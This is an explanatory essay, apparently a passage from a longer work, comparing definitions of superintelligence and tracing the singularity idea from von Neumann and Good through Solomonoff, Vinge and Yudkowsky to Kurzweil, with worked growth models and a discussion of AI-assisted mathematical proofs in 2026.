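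The name "domain-specific superintelligence" is unfortunate, because such a system is not a superintelligence by either of Bostrom's definitions. Superhuman skill in one domain also doesn't imply much intelligence of any other sort. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's example that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do.

### DeepMind's higher bar

The DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026 and since revised, places AGI, ASI and universal AI on one scale. AGI is roughly as intelligent as a single person and reaches the median human level on most cognitive tasks. A machine has to outperform organisations to count as an ASI.

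Genewein and colleagues describe the test as a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and knowledge of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform such groups on virtually any task that people care about, perhaps ten times faster. At that speed, an ASI compared with 20,000 experts would have one year to outperform 200,000 person-years of skilled work.

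For some tasks, a large group is worse than one good person. For example, twenty thousand people voting on chess moves would probably lose to a grandmaster. Genewein and colleagues therefore let the human side use whatever works best, such as its most able member or a team of the ideal size. This makes their definition of ASI much more demanding than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which only requires beating individuals.

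Under an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would fail this test even in chess if a grandmaster's advice still made it slightly stronger.

Genewein and colleagues reject this definition for two reasons. First, it raises the bar further, possibly by a great deal, because people who use AI to extend their own abilities might still add something long after machines had become superhuman. Second, it encourages the mistaken belief that people would be obsolete once they could add nothing to an ASI's thinking. People would still have to direct the ASI towards results they find worthwhile.

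Universal AI is the theoretical top of the scale. Its exact mathematical description is a hypothetical agent called AIXI. AIXI first treats every world that a computer could simulate as possible, giving more weight to simpler ones. After each observation, it revises those weights and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores when it expects the knowledge to increase its long-run reward and stops when it is sure enough. No computer, however large, can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it.

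AIXI is unbeatable only on average over all possible tasks, so a program specialised for one set of tests can still outperform it on them. Because AIXI is a method of learning, Genewein and colleagues say the fair comparison is with the whole procedure for designing and training a language model, not with a model already trained on text from the internet.

### The Legg-Hutter score

The average that AIXI maximises is the Legg-Hutter score. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) begins with an informal definition: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula turns each part of that sentence into mathematics:

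Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a simulated world. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
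- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that using Occam's razor well is part of being intelligent.

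A toy example with three environments shows how the sum works. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward each time it switches buttons. The rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so they never add up to more than 1. The third is chess. The complexities and results below are invented, and real complexities would be much larger.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner | Generalist |
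|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Switching buttons pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | | **0.001** | **0.325** | **0.338** |

The simple learner's score is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 + 0, or 0.325. It can't play chess, yet it scores over 300 times as high as a perfect chess player that can't work out which button to press. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program. They note that Kasparov would still have been formidable if the rules of chess had changed, while Deep Blue would have needed its programmers.

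The generalist's chess adds only about 0.0006 to its score. The toy example exaggerates this effect, because complicated environments vastly outnumber simple ones and together have much more weight than the one game has here. Still, two very capable agents will both do well in the easiest environments, so any large difference between them must come from the harder ones.

In principle, the formula rates a broad learner as more intelligent than a system that excels only in a narrow field. It also puts AGI and ASI on a continuous scale, with a maximum far above human performance. An agent that does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, always scores higher.

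The formula can't give an exact score for any real system, because no program can compute K for every environment and nobody can test an agent in infinitely many of them. Researchers can only approximate the score, and Legg and Hutter concede that for complicated agents with different strengths, it is usually hard to prove which would score higher. The formula also doesn't define where AGI ends and ASI begins. Genewein and colleagues say that they don't use the score literally, and that their categories need only be far enough apart for the difference to be clear.

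The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. K also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes any K by at most a fixed amount, which is small for reasonable languages. But a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand, so that amount would have to be very small for the weights to stay similar.

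### Hard cases

AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, does something no biologist can do, but it is clearly only a domain-specific superintelligence. Although its results matter far more than winning at Go, the definitions don't depend on importance.

A large corporation can design an airliner, which no individual can. But Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community in 1998 because they are not intellects and do much worse than a human brain in many fields. His example was that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

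That example is not very convincing for a company, which can send its best talker to the meeting. The claim that a company is not an intellect has also become awkward, since Bostrom's later category of collective superintelligence covers systems made up of smaller intellects. A better reason to exclude companies is that they aren't good enough. A company can usually match its best employee at any given task, and on some large projects it does far better, but at writing a poem or judging a person's character it does no better than the one person it assigns. For Genewein and colleagues the answer follows at once, because large corporations are part of the standard that an ASI has to beat. (They do refer in passing to "superintelligent social and organizational entities" made of humans, so even they don't always keep to their own definition.)

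Now suppose that an AI at the median human level runs as a million copies. Working at human speed, they do a million years of work in one year, five times as much as 20,000 experts do in ten years. Unlike human workers, they can also be copied after training. If one trains as a tax lawyer, its owner can have a thousand tax lawyers the same afternoon, each with the same memories.

But more hours of work are not the same as more ability. A million copies could search a vast archive or test many designs, because those jobs can be split into parts. They would do much worse at a problem that depends on one difficult idea, because adding copies doesn't help if none of them can understand it.

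Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each sped up by orders of magnitude, would be an ASI. Elsewhere in the report, they leave open which kinds of problem such groups can solve and whether near-identical copies can gain from specialising as human teams do. The more cautious position seems right, because an ASI has to be superhuman at virtually all tasks, and a million copies of a mediocre AI would be superhuman only at tasks that are easy to divide among them. A million copies of an expert-level AI would be a much stronger candidate.

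A single system that equals human experts in every field but exceeds them in none is not a superintelligence under Bostrom's 1998 definition, because it is not smarter than the best human brains in any field. It does qualify under his 2014 definition if "humans" means people in general. Genewein and colleagues say that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between what they call AGI and ASI.

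Much of the difficulty comes from the doubtful assumption that a system could match specialists in every field without surpassing humans at anything. Many problems span several fields, and a system equally expert in medicine, patent law and chemical engineering would find things that three separate specialists would miss, so it would soon be above human level at something. If it somehow never surpassed humans at anything, "superintelligence" would be the wrong word, because it would have superhuman breadth but only human performance in any one field.

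### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate.

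As Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

Genewein and colleagues list other such results: a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger version of the fluid-flow result.

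By Bostrom's standard, the case that AI is superhuman at proving theorems is now strong. The best human brains had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without proving it. The DeepMind standard is harder to apply, because tens of thousands of mathematicians never worked on the problem as one coordinated team. But mathematicians had many times the ten years that standard allows, and a run of results in different branches of mathematics is better evidence of reliable superiority than a single success.

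A human contributed to the Riemann proof, which complicates the comparison. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Together they proved what the rest of the field had not, but because the machine did not do it alone, the proof would not count under the "human obsolescence" definition, even within mathematics.

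Mathematicians also explain their proofs, and the explanation is often what other mathematicians want most. People now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't really know why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

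The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing framework, and producing a new framework. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far, including proofs of new theorems, mostly in the first two groups, and suggest that an ASI may need the third. Demis Hassabis proposed a similar test in 2025, asking whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. The Riemann proof might contain a new framework, but it is very hard to tell without a readable version.

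The results are therefore good evidence of superhuman ability in one domain but very little evidence of full superintelligence. The phrase "domain-specific superintelligence" doesn't fit Claude perfectly either, because Bostrom's category is for systems like Deep Blue that can't work outside their own area, while Claude also writes software and answers letters. Claude is more accurately described as a general system with uneven abilities, which has reached in one domain the level that superintelligence requires in almost every domain.

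To justify the stronger claim, researchers would need to find a similar lead over human experts in fields such as medicine, management and negotiation. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. On ordinary desktop work, however, OpenAI's Astra, a comparably advanced model, achieved a respectable score that was well short of perfect.

### A moving baseline and a missing scale

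All these definitions measure machines against people, and people can do more as their tools improve. An engineer with a laptop can do things that an engineer with a slide rule could not, so a machine that was far above human level in one decade might be only slightly above it in the next. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer, so nothing would ever count as superhuman.

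Genewein and colleagues respond by holding the baseline constant. Their AGI equals the median person of today. They allow their experts only the technology and textbooks of 2010, and judge that ten years with those would not be enough to build an ASI first.

This solves the logical problem, although the date is arbitrary. It also makes the test impossible to run, since nobody can isolate 20,000 experts with old computers for a decade. Genewein and colleagues admit that such a benchmark would be completely impractical and that people might not immediately recognise an ASI if they had one. A rough substitute, and the best evidence available in practice, is the historical record of problems that whole research fields had tried and failed to solve by 2010, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

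Another objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so nothing can be "far above" human intelligence on one scale. People, octopuses and chess programs are good at different things. On this view, minds differ along many dimensions, and it often makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent.

The Legg-Hutter score is a partial reply, because it combines performance on every computable task into one number. Genewein and colleagues accept that two agents with similar scores can have very different strengths, and that the abilities of real systems may remain uneven as they improve. If "all computable tasks" seems too broad, they suggest giving more weight to tasks of present or future human interest. But choosing those weights means deciding which tasks matter more, and people who reject a single scale would reject that decision too.

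The definition of superintelligence itself provides a simpler answer. Two minds with different strengths are hard to rank, but a mind that is better at everything ranks higher however anyone weighs the tasks. The objection therefore weakens claims about the middle of the scale, such as whether today's models are more intelligent than people, more than it weakens the idea of superintelligence. Two words in the definition remain unclear, because "virtually" requires a decision about which failures are unimportant and "far" has no unit of measurement.

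### Neither all-knowing nor all-powerful

An ASI could far exceed human ability and still face many limits. Genewein and colleagues list several that would apply to any ASI, including some from physics. No signal travels faster than light, so a message sent along the Earth's surface takes at least a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the world. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would experience that wait as about 18 hours. Computation also uses energy, and a finite space can hold only a finite amount of information.

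Other limits come from the physical world. If nobody can simulate a living body accurately enough, learning what a drug does over five years takes five years. Building a factory takes time and materials, no matter how good the plans are.

An ASI would also lack some information, since measurements are never perfectly precise and some facts leave no evidence. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. A man points to twenty $10 notes in turn, asking "Yes or No?" each time, and hands over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player always says yes. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. More intelligence would not have helped, because nothing in the first twelve rounds hinted at the danger.

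Mathematics also limits what an ASI could do. No program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Playing provably perfect chess would mean searching more positions than even an ASI could.

These limits are real, but they help little in predicting what an ASI could do. Chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly, because a good approximation is enough. An approximation may or may not be enough to cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Genewein and colleagues argue that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find one and run it.

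## The technological singularity before Kurzweil

The speed of light and the time it takes to build a factory would limit both a superintelligence and a technological singularity, although the word "singularity" suggests a curve that rises to infinity. Of the four main texts behind the idea before Kurzweil, only a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff contains such a curve, and Solomonoff didn't use the word. The other three are one sentence in a memoir, an argument about machines that design machines, and an essay by a science-fiction writer.

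### Von Neumann's remark

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote *John von Neumann* (1958) in memory of his friend. In it, he recalls a conversation with him about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". These seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity", which Ulam does not discuss further.

The words are Ulam's paraphrase, although later writers often treat them as a quotation. For example, Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* introduces them with "Here's what he said". Ulam gives no date for the conversation. He also told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written his first draft in haste (Ulam, 1957), so the exact wording deserves little weight.

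"Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a mathematical function behaves especially wildly. The Singularity Hypothesis blog post *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) takes the remark as a "cryptic call" to explore a mathematical singularity. This seems a stretch, because Ulam gives no equation, and in the sentence just before, von Neumann worries that people may lose interest in science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". History was his main interest after science, and the remark sounds more like a historian's than a mathematician's. It is more surprising that the remark doesn't mention intelligent machines, since he was working on a theory of automata towards the end of his life.

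### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good connected the idea to intelligent machines several years before his famous paper. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but that giving it the potential of a baby Newton would add only slightly to that cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

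The 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has the version that everyone quotes. It goes in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

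The third step is reasonable. If people designed the first machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their design. The fourth step needs a further assumption. Suppose that the second machine is better than the first by 10 points on some scale, the third adds 5 points, the fourth 2.5, and so on. The machines would go on improving for ever but would never get more than 20 points above the first. An explosion requires that the gains don't shrink like this, which Good's definition can't guarantee, so "unquestionably" is too strong. (The philosophers David Chalmers and David Thorstad have since examined this step closely.)

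In a note to the 1962 essay, Good explained that "explosive" meant far faster than any science had developed before. He expected medicine, for instance, to make "giant strides every month". He did not mean that anything would become infinite.

Good also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave this condition out. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the whole passage, including his next remark, that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point outside science fiction. In 1959 he had written that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

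Good expected an ultraintelligent machine too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1965 he thought it more probable than not that one would exist before the end of the century. He considered a superhuman machine the most likely route to an intelligence explosion, but if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, his alternative was to breed human geniuses and rely on them instead.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

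Whether an explosion reaches infinity depends on how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Exponential growth means that a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size. If x starts at 1, then:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = e^(kt)

In the simplest hyperbolic case, the rate is proportional to the square of x:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = 1/(1 − kt)

A square can arise when growth helps in two ways at once. A laboratory that doubles its number of researchers might make twice as many discoveries. If those researchers also work twice as fast because of tools they have invented, it would make four times as many.

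The second solution comes from dividing both sides of the equation by x² and integrating, which gives 1 − 1/x = kt. As x grows without limit, 1/x approaches 0, so kt approaches 1. When k is 0.1 a year, x grows without limit as t approaches 10 years.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

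Both quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10 percent a year. The exponential one doubles every 6.9 years and takes 138 years to reach a million. Each doubling of the hyperbolic one takes half as long as the one before, so it passes a million about five minutes before the end of year 10.

If x grows at a rate proportional to any power of x above 1, it becomes infinite at a finite date. With x to the power 1.1, this happens at year 100. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that x can also grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. If the rate is proportional to x times its own logarithm, the exponent itself grows exponentially, but x is finite at every date. A forecaster can therefore expect "faster than exponential" progress without expecting a singularity in the mathematical sense.

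### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985), one of the founders of AI research, set out a series of milestones. The first was the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where modern AI began. Later ones were a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and a machine that could read almost any English text. Milestone E was a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for. Milestone F was a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and G was a machine with many times that capacity. Milestone E falls short of AGI because it covers only some fields, while G is close to superintelligence within a single field.

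His model covers the last stretch, from F to G. It has two quantities, both set to 1 at the start:

- c is the effective size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together.
- x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys.

Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

R is the rate of spending on AI. If R is 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. In the first equation, the number of new machines depends on the money spent and how much each dollar buys. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. It was doubling about every four years, so Solomonoff set the constant A to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. If the community doubles in size, the doubling time falls to two years.

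Combining the equations gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² makes the growth hyperbolic. Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. (His arithmetic was slightly off; the exact solutions are about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because by the end cheaper computing accounts for nearly all the growth.

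In 1985 he also guessed that hardware equal to a human brain would cost $10 million, so hardware equal to 10,000 brains would cost $100 billion. At the rate of improvement at the time, that would fall to $100 million in forty years, by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1 and puts the "infinity point" around 2036. This assumes that somebody has already built a human-level machine to copy, and he thought that even the general theory needed for one might take one to fifty years.

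Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinite result usually means the equations are breaking down near that point, and he expected growth by a factor of at least 100 instead. He compared this to relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers, computers and the rest of a century's advances all arriving in one year.

He was least confident that the price of computing would keep falling steadily, since the fall so far had depended on a series of completely new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. The second equation is also weak because it assumes that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes two effects that economists use to explain why this may fail: researchers duplicate each other's work, and new ideas get harder to find. Solomonoff's afterthoughts to his own paper suggest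 the opposite could happen with machines. People can share ideas only by talking and writing, while the parts of one large machine would have full access to each other, so doubling its size might more than double its output. Nobody knew in 1985 which effect would be larger, and whether the curve is hyperbolic depends on it.

### Why the curve would bend first

Physics rules out infinity in any quantity that needs matter, energy or space. Sandberg (2009) points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even if a civilisation expanded at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. A one-kilogram system one metre across can store at most about 10^43 bits. Kurzweil derived formulas for hyperbolic growth in 2005 but rejected them because resources are finite, according to Singularity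 Hypothesis.

These ceilings are so high that growth could be astonishing long before reaching them. A much closer limit is the time each round of improvement takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. The equation dx/dt = kx² assumes that every improvement immediately starts to produce the next, but in practice someone has to design, build and test the new system first.

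In the example with k = 0.1, if the improvements arrive once a year, so that x rises by 0.1x² at the end of each year, x is only about 6 at year 10, when the continuous version is infinite. At year 15, x passes 16,000, but it stays finite in every later year. It could reach infinity only if the rounds kept getting shorter, quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. According to the paper, it is highly unlikely that anyone could shorten them indefinitely.

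The most famous hyperbolic forecast failed for a similar reason. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and roughly eight billion people are alive. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* explains that the exact date was mostly a joke, and that population can't do more than double in each generation however good the technology is. Sandberg reports that population stopped following the curve around 1970.

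A growth curve can still be accurate before it reaches an impossible endpoint. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, which only mark where it stops applying. Sandberg complains that some people ignore the technological singularity altogether because they assume it must involve an infinite quantity. Whether past growth was hyperbolic is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. The economist Robin Hanson found that three exponential periods fitted the past two million years of world output well, and better than a hyperbola did. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years in the farming period and every 6.3 years in the industrial period. On his account, growth has twice jumped to a much higher rate and may do so again, without becoming infinite at any date.

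Most "singularities" in the literature are of this non-mathematical sort. Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term. Only "infinite progress" requires a quantity to become infinite, and he says few people, if any, find it plausible. The others include a shift to a new form of organisation and the moment when growth is fastest and about to slow down. A singularity need not involve acceleration either. If machine ability rises at a constant rate from a very low level, people may hardly notice until it crosses the fairly narrow range between a dull person and a genius, and then be surprised.

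### Vinge's four routes

In his 1983 article in *Omni*, which Transpolitica quotes, Vernor Vinge called the coming change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole". His comparison was about what people could see, not how fast anything would grow.

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) lists four ways in which science might create an intelligence greater than the human one:

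- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, perhaps together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The third and fourth routes enhance people instead of building a separate machine, and the second does some of both. Vinge thought that enhancing people with computers, which he called "intelligence amplification", was probably much easier than pure AI, because the human brain has already solved the hardest problems. He believed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He recommended several projects, including chess teams that combined people with computers. He also thought that the internet might lead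 to the Singularity first.

He had hoped this approach would also be safer but ended up unsure. Evolution made people competitive, often to a deadly degree, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human.

Vinge based his forecast on steady progress in hardware because three of the routes depend on it. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if nobody could automate the design of ever more complex hardware, progress would level off in the early 2000s. The world would then have some very powerful machines, but none would "wake up".

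### Does prediction fail?

Vinge called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. A mind that could do this much faster still would, in his view, be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals. He had noticed that other science-fiction writers, who once set their unknowable futures millions of years ahead, now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable quite soon.

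However, speed alone would not make the future unknowable. Five years before Bostrom, Vinge distinguished faster minds ("weak superhumanity") from better ones ("strong superhumanity"), also using the example of a speeded-up dog. The argument that the future would be unpredictable is much better for strong superhumanity, since people might at least recognise the aims of a fast human mind.

Even then, "unpredictable" must leave room for some predictions. Vinge predicted that strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows and would copy and merge parts of themselves. Transpolitica gives the example of a nuclear bomb wired to a random trigger. People can't tell when it will go off, but they know the result will be devastating. Similarly, someone who loses every game to a chess program can't foresee its moves but can foresee losing. It seems reasonable that people could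 not work out the plans or inventions of much smarter minds but could still rule out some things, such as faster-than-light signals.

Vinge described the change as "an exponential runaway", but exponential growth is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Sandberg notes that Vinge's essay contains no quantitative model. Vinge suggests that each generation of minds would take less time to create the next, but whether growth would become infinite or just very fast depends on how quickly those times shrink.

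### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mashing several ideas together into "Singularity paste". He separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
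| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind | Predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
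| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make minds smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, so superintelligence follows rapidly | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support each other. Technology could speed up until it produces a mind smarter than any person, which then improves itself and makes the world very strange. Vinge's essay contains all three ideas. He uses a hardware trend to date the event, Good's argument to explain the runaway self-improvement, and describes what follows as unpredictable. Yudkowsky's table entry for Vinge is therefore slightly oversimplified.

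The strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event-horizon school would object that nobody can know what such minds will do by then. The intelligence-explosion school would object that the trend reflects the speed of human engineers, and that progress would be much faster once machines took over the research. Those two schools also disagree with each other, although Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. The intelligence-explosion school predicts that superintelligence will rapidly follow the first smarter-than-human minds, but the strong event-horizon claim rules out predictions about that period.

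Vinge's forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 is consistent with his event horizon, because it covers only the arrival and he holds that prediction fails afterwards. Transpolitica doubts that even the arrival can be dated, because breakthroughs in software, such as the sudden success of neural networks around 2012, don't follow a smooth curve. The event horizon conflicts more sharply with dated forecasts that also describe life afterwards, such as Kurzweil's, which says that people will merge with their machines.

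## Kurzweil's Singularity: people merging with machines

Kurzweil thinks he can describe life after 2045 because he expects people to take part in the Singularity and become intelligent enough to understand it. He forecasts machines far above human level in the 2030s, but he sees them as a means of enhancing people. In 2045, he expects people who agree to connect their brains to computers to become vastly more intelligent.

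### The definitions of 2005 and 2024

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as a future period when technology advances so quickly, and affects people so deeply, that it irreversibly transforms their lives. Two pages later, he writes that the Singularity will be the "culmination" of merging human thought and existence with technology. The initial definition does not require this merger, since a cure for ageing and a few equally major inventions, all within a decade, might be enough to meet it.

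Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a page of questions and answers about his book of the same name, distinguishes the merger of people with machines from the Singularity. Asked whether the merger is the Singularity, he replies, "No, that's just the precursor." He expects machine intelligence to then keep redesigning itself, with the Singularity coming when people without enhancements can no longer follow technical progress. But he wasn't consistent. Smith, a blogger at *The Times of Israel*, quotes another definition from the 2005 book, in which the Singularity is itself an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions" through merger.

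In the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil settles on a definition based on the growth of minds. He writes in the introduction that people will merge with AI and gain "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us", and he calls this event the Singularity. Losey (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*, quotes the fullest version, from page 73. There Kurzweil writes that once human minds are free of the skull and run on something millions of times faster than brain tissue, they can grow exponentially, until intelligence has expanded "millions-fold". He calls this "the core of my definition of the Singularity".

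If machines did all the inventing and nobody ever connected a brain to one, that could satisfy Kurzweil's first 2005 definition but not his 2024 one. The 2024 definition is better for most purposes because it describes something that has to happen to people, and an observer in 2045 could check whether it had.

Kurzweil does not predict anything infinite in either book. In 2005 he wrote that growth rates would stay finite, though they would look almost vertical to unenhanced people. In 2024 he wrote of the word "singularity", "I use the term as a metaphor."

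### What the multiples measure

Kurzweil's forecasts involve growth by thousands, millions, a billion, and trillions of trillions. Much of the variation comes from measuring different things:

| Multiple | When | What is larger or faster | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands (2024 book) | 2030s | Capacity of the machine part of a person's mind | The biological part of the same mind |
| Millions (2024 book) | 2045 | Computing power available to a person | What that person's biology supplies |
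| Millions (2024 book) | 2045 | Speed of the hardware | Brain tissue |
| A billion (2005 questions and answers) | 2045 | Machine intelligence created in that one year | All human intelligence in 2005 |
| Trillions of trillions (2005 book) | 2100 | The machine part of human intelligence | Unaided human intelligence |

The last two figures roughly match the growth rate Kurzweil expected in 2005, when he predicted that machine intelligence would at least double every year. Going from a billion in 2045 to a trillion trillion in 2100 takes about 50 doublings in 55 years.

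The million and the billion are harder to reconcile. If eight billion people each became a million times more intelligent, their total intelligence would be a million times that of all humans today, which is a thousandth of the 2005 figure. Machines outside anyone's head might account for the rest, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of Kurzweil, quotes him as saying that people will multiply their own effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging. He seems to have kept the date for that increase but made the multiple a thousand times smaller, and he mentions no such revision in his 2024 introduction.

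The computing power, at least, can be priced. In a passage in Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, Kurzweil puts the brain at about 100 trillion computations a second and expects $1,000 to buy 7 million times that in 2053. In the 2024 book, he estimates that computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. If that trend holds, $1,000 in 2045 would buy roughly 109,000 brains' worth, and a million brains' worth would be affordable at about $9,100.

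PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'* calls that promise "so abstract as to be essentially meaningless". This seems fair, because nobody has a unit for measuring whether one person is a million times as intelligent as another. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "neither brain size nor computer capacity is the sole determinant of intelligence". A million times the computing power might produce a far smaller gain in what a person can understand.

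### The six epochs

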